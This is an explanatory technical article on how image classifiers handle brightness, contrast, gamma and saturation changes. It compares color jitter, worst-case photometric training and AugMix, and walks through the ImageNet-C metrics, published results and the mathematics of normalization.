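# Worst-case brightness, contrast and gamma training, and accuracy under photometric corruptions and low light

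## Brightness, contrast and gamma changes, and three ways to train for them

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Developers train it on labeled photographs and then use it on new ones, where the lighting may be quite different. Dusk darkens a scene, glare brightens it, and haze lowers its contrast. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) lists lighting, weather, background color and rotation among the natural variations that make deep networks fail. A photometric change alters pixel intensities or colors but not shapes or positions, so the correct label stays the same unless the change is strong enough to hide the object.

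Developers can prepare a classifier for such changes by altering the training photographs. Color jitter draws brightness, contrast and saturation settings at random. Worst-case photometric training searches for the setting that hurts the current model most on each photograph, and trains on that. AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) blends several randomly edited copies of a photograph and penalizes the model when its predictions differ between versions. No published study appears to test all three methods on both real photographs taken in poor light and the brightness, contrast and saturation images of ImageNet-C, a benchmark of synthetically altered photographs. Judging which method adds the most accuracy on these images therefore means combining mathematics with experiments that each cover only part of the comparison.

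### The changes and their formulas

Let x be a pixel value on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full intensity. A color image has three such values at each pixel, for red, green and blue. Every change described here is global, meaning that one setting applies to the whole image.

Additive brightness adds a constant b to every value. Multiplicative gain multiplies every value by a factor a. A contrast change multiplies each value's distance from the image's mean gray level m by a factor c. A gamma change raises each value to a power γ, where a power above 1 darkens the image and a power below 1 brightens it. The first three can push values outside the displayable range of 0 to 1, so software clips them, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The table applies these changes to an image of three gray pixels with values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, whose mean is 0.5.

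| Change | Formula | Setting | 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive brightness | clip(x + b) | b = 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7, 1 (from 1.1) |
| | | b = −0.2 | 0 (from −0.1), 0.3, 0.7 |
| Multiplicative gain | clip(a·x) | a = 0.5 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 |
| | | a = 1.5 | 0.15, 0.75, 1 (from 1.35) |
| Contrast about the mean | clip(c·x + (1 − c)·m) | c = 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| | | c = 1.5 | 0 (from −0.1), 0.5, 1 (from 1.1) |
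| Gamma | x^γ | γ = 2 | 0.01, 0.25, 0.81 |
| | | γ = 0.5 | 0.32, 0.71, 0.95 |

Two of the darkening rows, a gain of 0.5 and a gamma of 2, both take the middle pixel from 0.5 to 0.25. The gain darkens the bright pixel more, taking it from 0.9 to 0.45, while the gamma change takes it only to 0.81. For the dark pixel, gamma has the larger effect, taking it from 0.1 to 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the gain. A model that handles one kind of darkening may therefore not handle the other.

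Clipping destroys information. Adding 0.2 to pixels at 0.8, 0.9 and 1 leaves them all at 1 after clipping, and subtracting 0.2 then returns 0.8 for each of them. Any detail that depended on their differences, such as a white bird against a bright sky, can't be recovered. A pure gamma change needs no clipping because it keeps values between 0 and 1, but it can lose detail through rounding. An 8-bit image stores 256 levels, and a gamma of 2 maps the twelve darkest, 0 to 11, to 0 after rounding.

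Saturation changes apply only to color images. The usual formula blends each channel x with the pixel's gray value g, as clip(s·x + (1 − s)·g), so that s = 0 gives a gray image and s = 1 the original. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*, part of a widely used image library, g is 0.2989 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 has a gray value of about 0.43, and s = 0.5 changes it to 0.26, 0.46 and 0.66. A second definition converts the pixel to hue, saturation and value (HSV) and scales the saturation, which keeps the largest channel fixed. With the same factor, the original pixel becomes 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a good deal lighter than under the first definition.

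Papers and image libraries use "brightness" and "contrast" for different operations, so a claim about contrast means little without its formula. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) defines brightness as addition and contrast as multiplication, x·δ. In PyTorch's image library, multiplication is called brightness, and contrast means blending with the mean gray level. The *Adjustment* page of Kornia, another image library, lists both conventions. It attributes multiplication as "contrast" to a standard computer vision textbook and the OpenCV library, and blending to the Python imaging library PIL. "Contrast 0.5" can therefore turn the three gray pixels into 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, a dark image, or into 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a flatter image with the same average brightness. *Beyond Lp Norms* (Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang) also uses the term "gamma contrast".

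### Three training objectives

Write T_s(x) for the photograph x after a photometric change with setting s, which may be one number, such as a gamma value, or several. Let S be the range of permitted settings, y the correct label, and f_θ the classifier with weights θ. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the average loss on unaltered photographs small. Color jitter minimizes an average over settings too:

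$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P} \big[\, \ell(f_\theta(T_s(x)), y) \,\big]$$

Here P is the distribution from which the software draws settings. PyTorch's *ColorJitter* draws a brightness factor uniformly between max(0, 1 − b) and 1 + b. The developer picks b, so b = 0.4 gives factors from 0.6 to 1.4. The function also takes ranges for contrast, saturation and hue, but not gamma, so a developer who wants random gamma values has to add them separately.

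Worst-case photometric training replaces the inner average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{s \in S} \; \ell(f_\theta(T_s(x)), y) \Big]$$

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* uses this objective, where T can be any transformation with an adjustable setting. Suppose a photograph has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5 at three equally likely gamma values. Color jitter minimizes the mean loss, 1.0, and two thirds of its draws are settings that the model already handles. Worst-case training uses only the gamma value with loss 2.5, until another value has a higher loss. Any gamma value inside S can determine the training loss, even if it almost never occurs in practice, so the choice of range matters a great deal.

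Some training objectives fall between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the true maximum. *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) draws m random copies of each image and minimizes the highest loss among them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes probabilistic robustness, which requires the model to withstand all but a small proportion of perturbations.

AugMix has a different structure:

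$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x',x''} \, \mathrm{JS}\big(f_\theta(x);\, f_\theta(x');\, f_\theta(x'')\big) \Big]$$

The images x′ and x″ are two independently edited versions of x, and λ sets the weight of the second term. To make one edited version, Hendrycks and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Build three chains of edits. Each chain applies one, two or three randomly chosen operations in sequence, such as rotating, shifting or posterizing (cutting the number of intensity levels), at random strengths where the operation has a strength.
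2. Run the original photograph through each chain separately.
3. Draw three random weights that sum to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution, and add up the three results with those weights.
4. Draw a number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, and combine m parts of the original with 1 − m parts of the mixture.

With the default parameters, both distributions are uniform over the permitted values. If the three chains change a pixel of 0.5 to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is 0.46, and with m = 0.4 the final value is 0.476. Long chains of edits can make an image unlike anything a camera would record, and the two rounds of mixing bring it closer to the original.

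JS stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far several probability distributions lie apart. The model outputs a list of class probabilities for each version of the photograph: p, p′ and p″. With M as their average,

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, M] + \mathrm{KL}[p' \,\|\, M] + \mathrm{KL}[p'' \,\|\, M]\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, sums p·log(p/M) over the classes. The result is 0 when the three predictions agree and can never exceed log 3. The correct label enters only through the unaltered photograph. The edited versions teach the model to be consistent, whereas color jitter and worst-case training attach the label directly to the altered image.

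Hendrycks and colleagues left brightness, contrast, color and sharpness edits out of the chains, along with noise and blur, so that training would not overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The published AugMix therefore tests whether training on a variety of other edits helps with brightness and contrast changes. PyTorch's *AugMix*, however, has an option to use all operations, which is on by default. It is an image transformation, so it leaves the consistency term to the developer. The description of MosaicML's *AugMix* gives contrast as an example of an edit. A result under the name AugMix may thus come from a model that did train on contrast changes. AugMax, a variant from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), chooses the mixing weights to raise the loss.

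### Finding a harmful setting

The maximum in the worst-case objective has no formula, so training has to search for it. The simplest method, worst-of-k, draws k random settings, computes the loss at each and keeps the highest. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used it for rotations and shifts, and Sehwag and colleagues extended it to brightness and gamma. With k = 1 the method is plain random augmentation, and as k grows it approaches an exhaustive search. If a tenth of the permitted range fools the model on some photograph, at least one of ten independent uniform draws will land in that part with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With fifty draws, the probability is above 99%.

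Computing time limits k during training. Each candidate needs a forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction, but only the worst candidate needs a backward pass, in which the software computes how to change the weights. Engstrom and colleagues put the time for worst-of-10 training at roughly six times that of ordinary training. Trying every point on a grid is practical when only gamma varies, but twenty values each of brightness, contrast and gamma make 8,000 combinations per photograph.

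The alternative is to follow the slope of the loss. Hsiung and colleagues start from a random setting and repeat the update

$$s \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{S}\big(s + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\partial \ell / \partial s)\big)$$

where η is the step size and the clipping now keeps the setting inside its permitted range. With gamma limited to between 0.5 and 2 and a step of 0.1, a search at 1.2 moves to 1.3 if the loss rises in that direction. From 1.95 it would stop at 2. The slope comes from the chain rule: for every pixel, multiply the effect of that pixel on the loss by the effect of the setting on that pixel, and add up the products. Under additive brightness every unclipped pixel responds equally. Under gain the response is x, so bright pixels dominate, and under contrast it is x − m. For gamma it is x^γ·ln x, which near γ = 1 is strongest for pixels around 0.37 and vanishes at pure black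 and pure white. A pixel that stays clipped contributes nothing, and in a badly overexposed image the search has little to go on.

A gradient search can also miss the worst-case setting, because it climbs to the nearest peak in the loss and there may be a higher one elsewhere in the range. Sehwag and colleagues plotted the loss of one randomly chosen ImageNet photograph against the settings of several transformations, including gamma, and found curves with many separate peaks. They report very limited success with gradients and use worst-of-k instead. One photograph is weak evidence about the shape of the loss in general, but with only one or two settings to search, random draws are a precaution that takes little compute.

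Gradient search became known for working well in pixel-noise adversarial training, which also minimizes a worst-case loss but lets the search change each pixel separately, within a small limit. The transformation is x + δ, where δ has as many entries as the image has values, or 150,528 for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Random draws have almost no chance of finding the worst case in a space that large. A gamma change has only one free number, so the images it can produce from a given photograph form a single curve.

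The two also differ in how far they can move a pixel. Noise training under an L-infinity limit, which caps the change at every pixel, might allow a change of 8/255, or about 0.03. Halving an image's intensity moves a pixel of 0.9 by 0.45, about fourteen times as much. A very small additive brightness shift falls within the noise limit, as the special case in which all entries of δ are equal, but the darkening in images taken at dusk far exceeds it.

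### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy, which Sehwag and colleagues call benign accuracy, is the share of unaltered test photographs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when each photograph gets the most harmful setting that the search can find. A weak search can overstate robust accuracy, because a model that labels a photograph correctly under ten random settings may mislabel it under an eleventh. Sehwag and colleagues draw fifty settings per photograph when they test.

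Robust accuracy can be far lower than accuracy under typical changes. If a model mislabels every test photograph at exactly one of ten gamma values, and that value varies between photographs, its average accuracy over the ten values is 90% but its robust accuracy is zero. ImageNet-C, which applies preset changes at five severities, and a collection of night photographs both consist of fixed images. Testing on them involves no search for the worst change, so accuracy on either may not rise when robust accuracy does.

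## What the ImageNet-C brightness, contrast and saturation tests measure

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 object categories. They applied 15 main corruptions, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects, to every photograph at five severities, which gave 75 altered versions of each. Brightness belongs to the weather group and contrast to the digital group. Both follow fixed formulas, while some other corruptions vary at random between photographs (fog has a new cloud pattern each time).

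The released images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the brightness images have slight compression damage. According to the project's README, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, researchers should test on these files rather than regenerate the corruptions. Scores from regenerated images may differ a little from published ones.

### Calculating the mean corruption error

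The calculation starts from top-1 error, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is wrong. For a corruption c, let E(s, c) be the classifier's error at severity s. The corruption error (CE) divides its total over the five severities by the total for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and mCE averages the 15 results:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(s,c)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}(s,c)}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

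Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for how difficult each corruption is. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) gives AlexNet's average error as 56.5% on brightness and 85.3% on contrast. Suppose a classifier has brightness errors of 24%, 26%, 30%, 36% and 44% at the five severities. Its average error is 32%, so its CE is 32/56.5, or about 57%.

The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested has a brightness CE of 57% and a contrast CE of 71%. Its other thirteen CE values lie between 66% and 89%, and its mCE is 76.7%. Multiplying the CE values by AlexNet's errors gives error rates of about 32% on brightness and 61% on contrast. The network therefore makes almost twice as many mistakes on the contrast images, although its contrast CE is only about a quarter higher.

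Brightness and contrast make up two fifteenths of mCE. If this ResNet-50 made no mistakes on either, its mCE would fall by only 8.5 points. A more realistic goal is for its error on those images to match its 23.9% error on unaltered ones. Brightness CE would then be 42% and contrast CE 28%, and mCE would fall by less than 4 points.

mCE can therefore improve a lot while CE on the photometric corruptions barely changes. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise of several strengths lowered mCE from 77% to 65%. CE on Gaussian noise fell from 80% to 37%, but CE on brightness fell only from 57% to 56%, and on contrast from 71% to 69%. AugMix has a similar mCE, 65.3% in the README's table, but we can't tell from that number alone how much it helps with brightness or contrast.

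### The formulas and severities

The saturation test, saturate, is not one of ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions, so it doesn't affect mean corruption error (mCE). PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* lists it as a validation function, along with speckle noise, Gaussian blur and spatter. AlexNet's average error on saturate is 65.8%, which is higher than its error on brightness and lower than its error on contrast.

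The settings below are for full-size images and come from YAMLE, a machine learning package with code adapted from the ImageNet-C repository. YAMLE's documentation lists changes to image sizes, motion blur and an adversarial attack, so these three formulas should match the originals. V and S are a pixel's value and saturation in HSV, and m is the average of one color channel over the whole image.

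| Corruption | Formula | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | V becomes clip(V + b) | b = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | x becomes c·(x − m) + m | c = 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Saturate | S becomes clip(a·S + d) | a = 0.3, d = 0 | 0.1, 0 | 2, 0 | 5, 0.1 | 20, 0.2 |

V is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values. Raising it while hue and saturation stay fixed multiplies all three channels by the same factor, which differs from pixel to pixel. For gray pixels, this is the same as additive brightness. At severity 5, a gray pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.6, six times as bright, while one of 0.9 can only rise to 1. Black becomes a middle gray and every gray pixel from 0.5 upward becomes white, so detail in the brighter half of the range disappears and the image looks like an overexposed photograph.

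ImageNet-C's contrast formula pulls every pixel toward the photograph's average color, while PyTorch's pulls it toward a neutral gray. A picture of a lawn therefore fades to green in ImageNet-C and to gray in PyTorch. In an image with a mean of 0.5, gray pixels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.34, 0.5 and 0.66 at severity 1, and 0.48, 0.5 and 0.52 at severity 5. At severity 5, the whole range from black to white takes up about 13 of the 256 levels in an 8-bit file. Stretching the contrast afterward would recover the outlines of objects but not the finer shading lost to rounding.

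The first two severities of saturate reduce color and the last three intensify it, so images are nearly gray at severity 2 and vivid at severity 3. A pale blue pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80 becomes 0.72, 0.76 and 0.80 at severity 3. At severity 5 it becomes 0, 0.4 and 0.8, a strong blue. The added constants also tint gray pixels. The software assigns these pixels the hue red, so a gray of 0.5 becomes a dull pink of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Averaging over the five severities mixes these effects, and a classifier that relies heavily on color could do badly on the gray images and well on the vivid ones, or the reverse.

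### Darkness, gamma and high contrast

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe brightness as varying with daylight and contrast as being high or low depending on the lighting, but all five of their brightness settings brighten the image, and all five contrast settings reduce its contrast. A low brightness corruption error (CE) is therefore evidence that a classifier copes with overexposure, but not direct evidence of how it performs at dusk or night.

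The noise corruptions may be the part of ImageNet-C closest to low-light photography. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise can appear in poor light, and that shot noise arises because light comes in discrete particles. But the benchmark adds noise to photographs without darkening them, while real night photographs are often both dark and noisy.

None of the corruptions is a gamma change, but some gamma changes resemble the brightness test. For gray pixels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a gamma of 0.5 gives values within about 0.05 of those produced by brightness at severity 2. The main difference is at black, which gamma leaves at 0 and the brightness test raises to 0.2. Gamma changes that darken the image have no counterpart among the corruptions.

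The fog test overlaps with the contrast test because the fog program adds a cloud pattern and then rescales the image, which lowers the photograph's contrast. If the brightest pixel is 1, the photograph keeps 40% of its original contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. The haze varies across the image, so fog is not a global change, but a classifier that handles low contrast already handles part of the corruption.

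CIFAR-10-C, the 32-by-32-pixel equivalent of ImageNet-C, has contrast factors from 0.75 to 0.15 in YAMLE's code, compared with 0.4 to 0.05 for ImageNet-C. Its strongest brightness shift is 0.3 rather than 0.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their paper, found that results on 32-by-32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones. A method that performs best on CIFAR-10-C contrast might therefore not perform best on ImageNet-C contrast.

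### Training on the test corruptions

Training on brightness or contrast edits exposes a model to changes similar to some of those in the benchmark. The 2018 version of the paper ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages it and asks researchers to state clearly whether they have done it, but permits cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure how classifiers handle corruptions they were not trained on. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare networks for other blurs. Likewise, a model that scores well on the contrast test after contrast training could have learned to handle only one formula for changing contrast.

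AugMix leaves out brightness, contrast and color edits for this reason. A comment in MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.utils.augmentation_primitives* marks color edits as overlapping with the ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C tests. According to the comment, the original implementation drew the strength of these edits from a range that starts at 0.118 and whose upper limit depends on the intensity setting, with a limit of 0.28 at the lowest setting. The first two severities of the saturate test multiply saturation by 0.3 and 0.1. The color edit blends with gray instead of scaling saturation in HSV, but at the lowest intensity setting a model would still train on many washed-out photographs like those in the test.

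How much a training edit overlaps with the test depends on the edit's range. For example, color jitter with brightness and contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 can exactly reproduce the brightness corruption at severity 2 on a gray image with a mean of 0.5. Reducing the contrast to 0.714 and then multiplying the result by 1.4 changes pixel values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1, as the corruption does. The same jitter never reaches even the mildest contrast corruption, which uses a factor of 0.4. Lowering the jitter's minimum contrast factor to 0.1 would cover four of the five contrast severities, at least on gray images.

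Comparing color jitter with worst-case photometric training on ImageNet-C is reasonable if both use the same edits and ranges, because both then get the same amount of training on changes similar to those in the test. Comparing either with the published AugMix does not meet this condition. If jitter beat AugMix on contrast, the reason could simply be that jitter included contrast changes in training. That result would still be useful to a developer who expects low-contrast photographs and wants to train for them, but it would not show that jitter protects better against unfamiliar changes.

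Unlike brightness and contrast, saturate is one of the extra corruptions that the 2018 paper offered for training or validation, so training with saturation jitter does not break the rules for mCE. However, a model trained this way has already seen changes similar to those in the saturate test.

### Error rates of older and newer models

By 2019, ordinary progress in network design had already lowered errors on brightness and contrast. VGG-11, an older network, had a brightness CE of 75% and a contrast CE of 86%, compared with 57% and 71% for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute most of the improvement across ImageNet-C to better accuracy in general. To check this, they subtract each network's clean error, which leaves only the extra errors that a corruption causes. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has more of these extra errors than AlexNet. But it does better on brightness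 and contrast, where its extra errors are about 64% and 88% of AlexNet's.

Compared with unaltered photographs, ResNet-50 lost about 8 points of accuracy on the brightness images and 37 on the contrast images, so contrast left far more room for improvement. One remedy is to process the images rather than change the training edits. In the 2018 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich passed images through a filter that evens out local contrast and fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the results for five passes through the training data. The mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 74.5%, with small gains on nearly all corruptions.

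Papers on leading models tend to report one pooled ImageNet-C score, so separate results for the three photometric corruptions are hard to find for 2025 and 2026. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its large vision model, trained on images without labels, is the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models compared, including SigLIP 2 and other strong systems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) lists separate accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained with the much older DINO method: 60% on saturate, 59% on brightness and 52% on contrast. For AlexNet it lists 44%, 41% and 8%, in the same order, whereas AlexNet's averages on the full benchmark are 34%, 44% and 15%. The test conditions evidently differ, so these figures can't be compared with the 2019 ones.

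The broadest recent evidence comes from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which tested 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Besides testing on ImageNet-C, the study applied a random hue, saturation, contrast or brightness change to each ImageNet validation photograph. It reports the attack success rate, the share of correctly labeled photographs that a model mislabels after the change. Its "contrast" change is a gain that multiplies pixel values by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9, so unlike the ImageNet-C contrast test, it darkens about half of the photographs. Saturation factors have the same range.

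The paper's brightness setting is most likely a shift between −0.7 and 0.7. The paper describes it as adding a number between 0.3 and 1.7, but half of such additions would turn the whole image white, and no model lost more than 30% of its correct answers. Multiplying by 0.3 to 1.7 doesn't fit either, because it should do less harm than the wider contrast range, and brightness harmed every model more than contrast did.

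| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Saturation | Gain ("contrast") | Brightness | ImageNet-C, all corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 80.0% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 39.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 63.7% | 6.6% | 7.7% | 19.5% | 37.5% |
| SwinV2-L | 14 million | 87.2% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 86.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
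| SigLIP 2 SO400 | 22 billion | 74.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 16.7% |

The last four columns are attack success rates, so lower is better. DINOv2-G, the largest version of DINOv3's predecessor, lost at most 3.3 points of accuracy to brightness changes and 0.7 to gain or saturation changes. Even ResNet-50, in a version with higher clean accuracy than the 2019 one, lost at most 8 points to brightness changes and about 2 each to gain and saturation changes. Better training edits could add very little to the best models' accuracy under these random global changes.

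These averages can hide failures at extreme settings. Only about 5.6% of the gain factors are below 0.2, which leaves a photograph with less than a fifth of its intensity. In that range, ResNet-50 could mislabel half of the photographs it normally gets right, make no other new mistakes, and still match the 2.8% in the table. A worst-case search over the same factors would find many more errors than the random draws did.

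More training data does not reliably improve robustness. Across the six kinds of alteration that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, attack success rates were 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data. But larger models tend to have larger training sets, and in a fit that includes both data and model size, the difference associated with ten times as much data shrinks to 0.5 points, compared with 12.5 points for a model ten times as large. A comparison within one architecture, CLIP ViT-L/14, is more informative about photometric changes. Going from 400 million to 2.5 billion images chosen by the MetaCLIP method lowered the success rate of brightness changes only from 15.0% to 13.8%. With 2 billion quality-filtered images, the rate was 9.7%, so the choice of images seems to have mattered more than their number.

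The study can't isolate the effect of color jitter, because the 36 models differ in architecture, training method and much else. In its one training experiment, ResNet-50 models trained on photographs overlaid with patterned masks coped with new shapes but did worse on new color schemes. This hints that models need training on color changes to become robust to them, though a colored mask does not change the whole image.

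Its ImageNet-C results pool 19 corruptions, including saturate, using a random sample of 100,000 images at each severity. DINOv2-G's error rate rises from 3.3% at severity 1 to 19.0% at severity 5, and ResNet-50's from 16.4% to 65.4%. Strong corruptions still cause many errors in very good models, but the pooled figures can't be used to work out how many of those errors come from contrast. The random gain test doesn't help with this either, because multiplying an image by 0.1 keeps the ratios between its pixels, while the contrast corruption at severity 5 makes all the pixels nearly equal.

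## Mathematical arguments: when the worst setting matters more than a random one

Color jitter and worst-case photometric training can use the same range of settings. They then differ in how often the model trains on harmful settings, so searching for them can help most when random draws rarely find them.

### How often random draws reach harmful settings

Suppose that only gamma varies, and that the model mislabels a certain photograph in one tenth of the permitted range. ImageNet training commonly lasts 90 epochs, which means that the model sees every training photograph 90 times. If the software draws one gamma value uniformly each time, the chance of at least one draw from the harmful tenth is

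$$1 - 0.9^{90} \approx 99.99\%$$

The chance that the model has seen at least one harmful version of the photograph is 65% after ten epochs, and over all 90 it should see about nine. Random draws are very unlikely to miss a region this large.

The answer changes if harm depends on a coincidence. Let brightness, contrast and gamma vary independently, and suppose the model fails only when all three are in the worst tenth of their own ranges. These combinations make up 0.1³, or one thousandth, of the possibilities, so the chance of meeting one in 90 draws is

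$$1 - 0.999^{90} \approx 9\%$$

Random training would never produce the harmful combination for about nine photographs in ten. A worst-of-10 search makes 900 draws per photograph in the same number of epochs, which raises the chance of producing the combination at least once to 59%.

Photometric changes can often fool a model without brightness, contrast and gamma all being extreme at once. If any one of the three in its worst tenth is enough, 27% of random draws are harmful (1 − 0.9³). Changes can also reinforce each other. A gamma of 2 followed by a gain of 0.5 takes a pixel from 0.5 to 0.125, the same result as a gain of 0.25 alone, so two moderate settings may do as much harm as one extreme setting. The harmful combinations then occupy more than a small corner of the space.

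Seeing a harmful image once also doesn't guarantee that the model learns from it. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct label. The slope of this loss with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p, so images that the model already classifies well have little effect on its training. Suppose p is 0.99 at harmless settings and 0.1 at harmful ones. The slope then has size 0.01 for a harmless image and 0.9 for a harmful one, which is 90 times as large. The table applies this to the two examples above.

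| Harmful share of settings | Method | Reached at least once in 90 epochs | Share of training images that are harmful | Share of the total pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | One random draw | 99.99% | 10% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | Worst-of-10 | almost 100% | 65% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One random draw | 9% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Worst-of-10 | 59% | 1% | 48% |

Searching for the worst setting adds little when only one setting varies, because random training already gets most of its learning signal from the harmful images. When three settings interact, the search raises those images' share of the signal from 8% to about half.

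By Engstrom and colleagues' estimate, one worst-of-10 update takes about as long as six random updates. In the one-setting example, those six random updates would include 0.6 harmful images on average, compared with 0.65 for the worst-of-10 update. In the three-setting example, the search would produce ten times as many harmful images per update as random training, but only about 1.7 times as many in the same time.

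These calculations treat each photograph separately, although a model can apply what it learns from one to another. With 1.2 million training photographs, even a combination with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn comes up about 1,200 times per epoch. If that combination is harmful for most photographs, random training provides plenty of examples of it. The 9% figure matters more if each photograph has its own harmful combination.

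A developer can also make harmful settings more common without searching for them. If gamma is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2, only a third of draws brighten the image, because brightening requires a gamma below 1 and those values take up a third of the range. Drawing the logarithm of gamma uniformly makes brightening and darkening equally likely. It also roughly doubles the chance of a value between 0.5 and 0.55, from 3.3% to 6.9%.

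A better search than random draws might help find rare combinations of settings that cause large errors. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) looked for combinations of camera roll and contrast that mislead an aircraft landing system, which locates the corners of a runway and calculates the aircraft's position from them. Gradient search often did worse than random sampling. Their alternative assumes a limit on how quickly the error can change, divides the range of settings into boxes, and keeps subdividing those that could still contain the worst setting. Within ten rounds, it narrowed the search to less than a fifth of the range. The experiments used 100 images and measured errors in position, so they provide little direct evidence about classifiers. The study also concerns testing rather than training.

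### What normalization removes

Some photometric changes need no special training, because a preprocessing step can undo them. Standardizing an image means subtracting the mean μ of its pixel values and dividing by their standard deviation σ:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive gain a and an offset b turn each pixel into a·x + b. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the standardized value is

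$$\frac{a x_i + b - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} = z_i$$

If no pixel clips, standardizing an image cancels gain and offset exactly. It also cancels a contrast change by a factor c about the image mean m, since that is a gain of c with an offset of (1 − c)m. A classifier that receives only standardized images therefore has the same loss at every gain, offset and contrast setting, so its average loss equals its maximum. Neither random nor worst-case training on these changes can improve the model.

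Gamma does not cancel in this way, but it becomes a gain if the software takes logarithms first:

$$\ln(a x^{\gamma}) = \ln a + \gamma \ln x$$

Taking logarithms of the pixel values turns a gain into an offset and gamma into a gain, so standardizing the logarithms removes both. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) uses the same relationship to estimate the gamma change between two images, by fitting a straight line through the origin to the logarithms of their pixel values. Standardizing doesn't remove an offset b added to the pixel values before taking logarithms, because ln(x + b) isn't a linear function of ln(x).

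The table applies both kinds of standardization to three gray pixels.

| Change | Pixel values | Standardized values | Standardized logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.37, 0.37, 1.00 |
| Gain of 0.5 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.37, 0.37, 1.00 |
| Offset of 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.34, 0.29, 1.05 |
| Gamma of 2 | 0.01, 0.25, 0.81 | −1.03, −0.32, 1.35 | −1.37, 0.37, 1.00 |
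| Gain of 1.5, clipped | 0.15, 0.75, 1 | −1.36, 0.33, 1.03 | −1.40, 0.53, 0.87 |

In the last row, neither method recovers the original values, because clipping stops the brightest pixel at 1 instead of 1.35.

Standardizing each color channel separately would undo ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, except for rounding and compression errors, which it would enlarge about twentyfold at severity 5. The brightness corruption is harder to undo because it adds the same amount to all three channels only in gray pixels, and because it clips brighter pixels.

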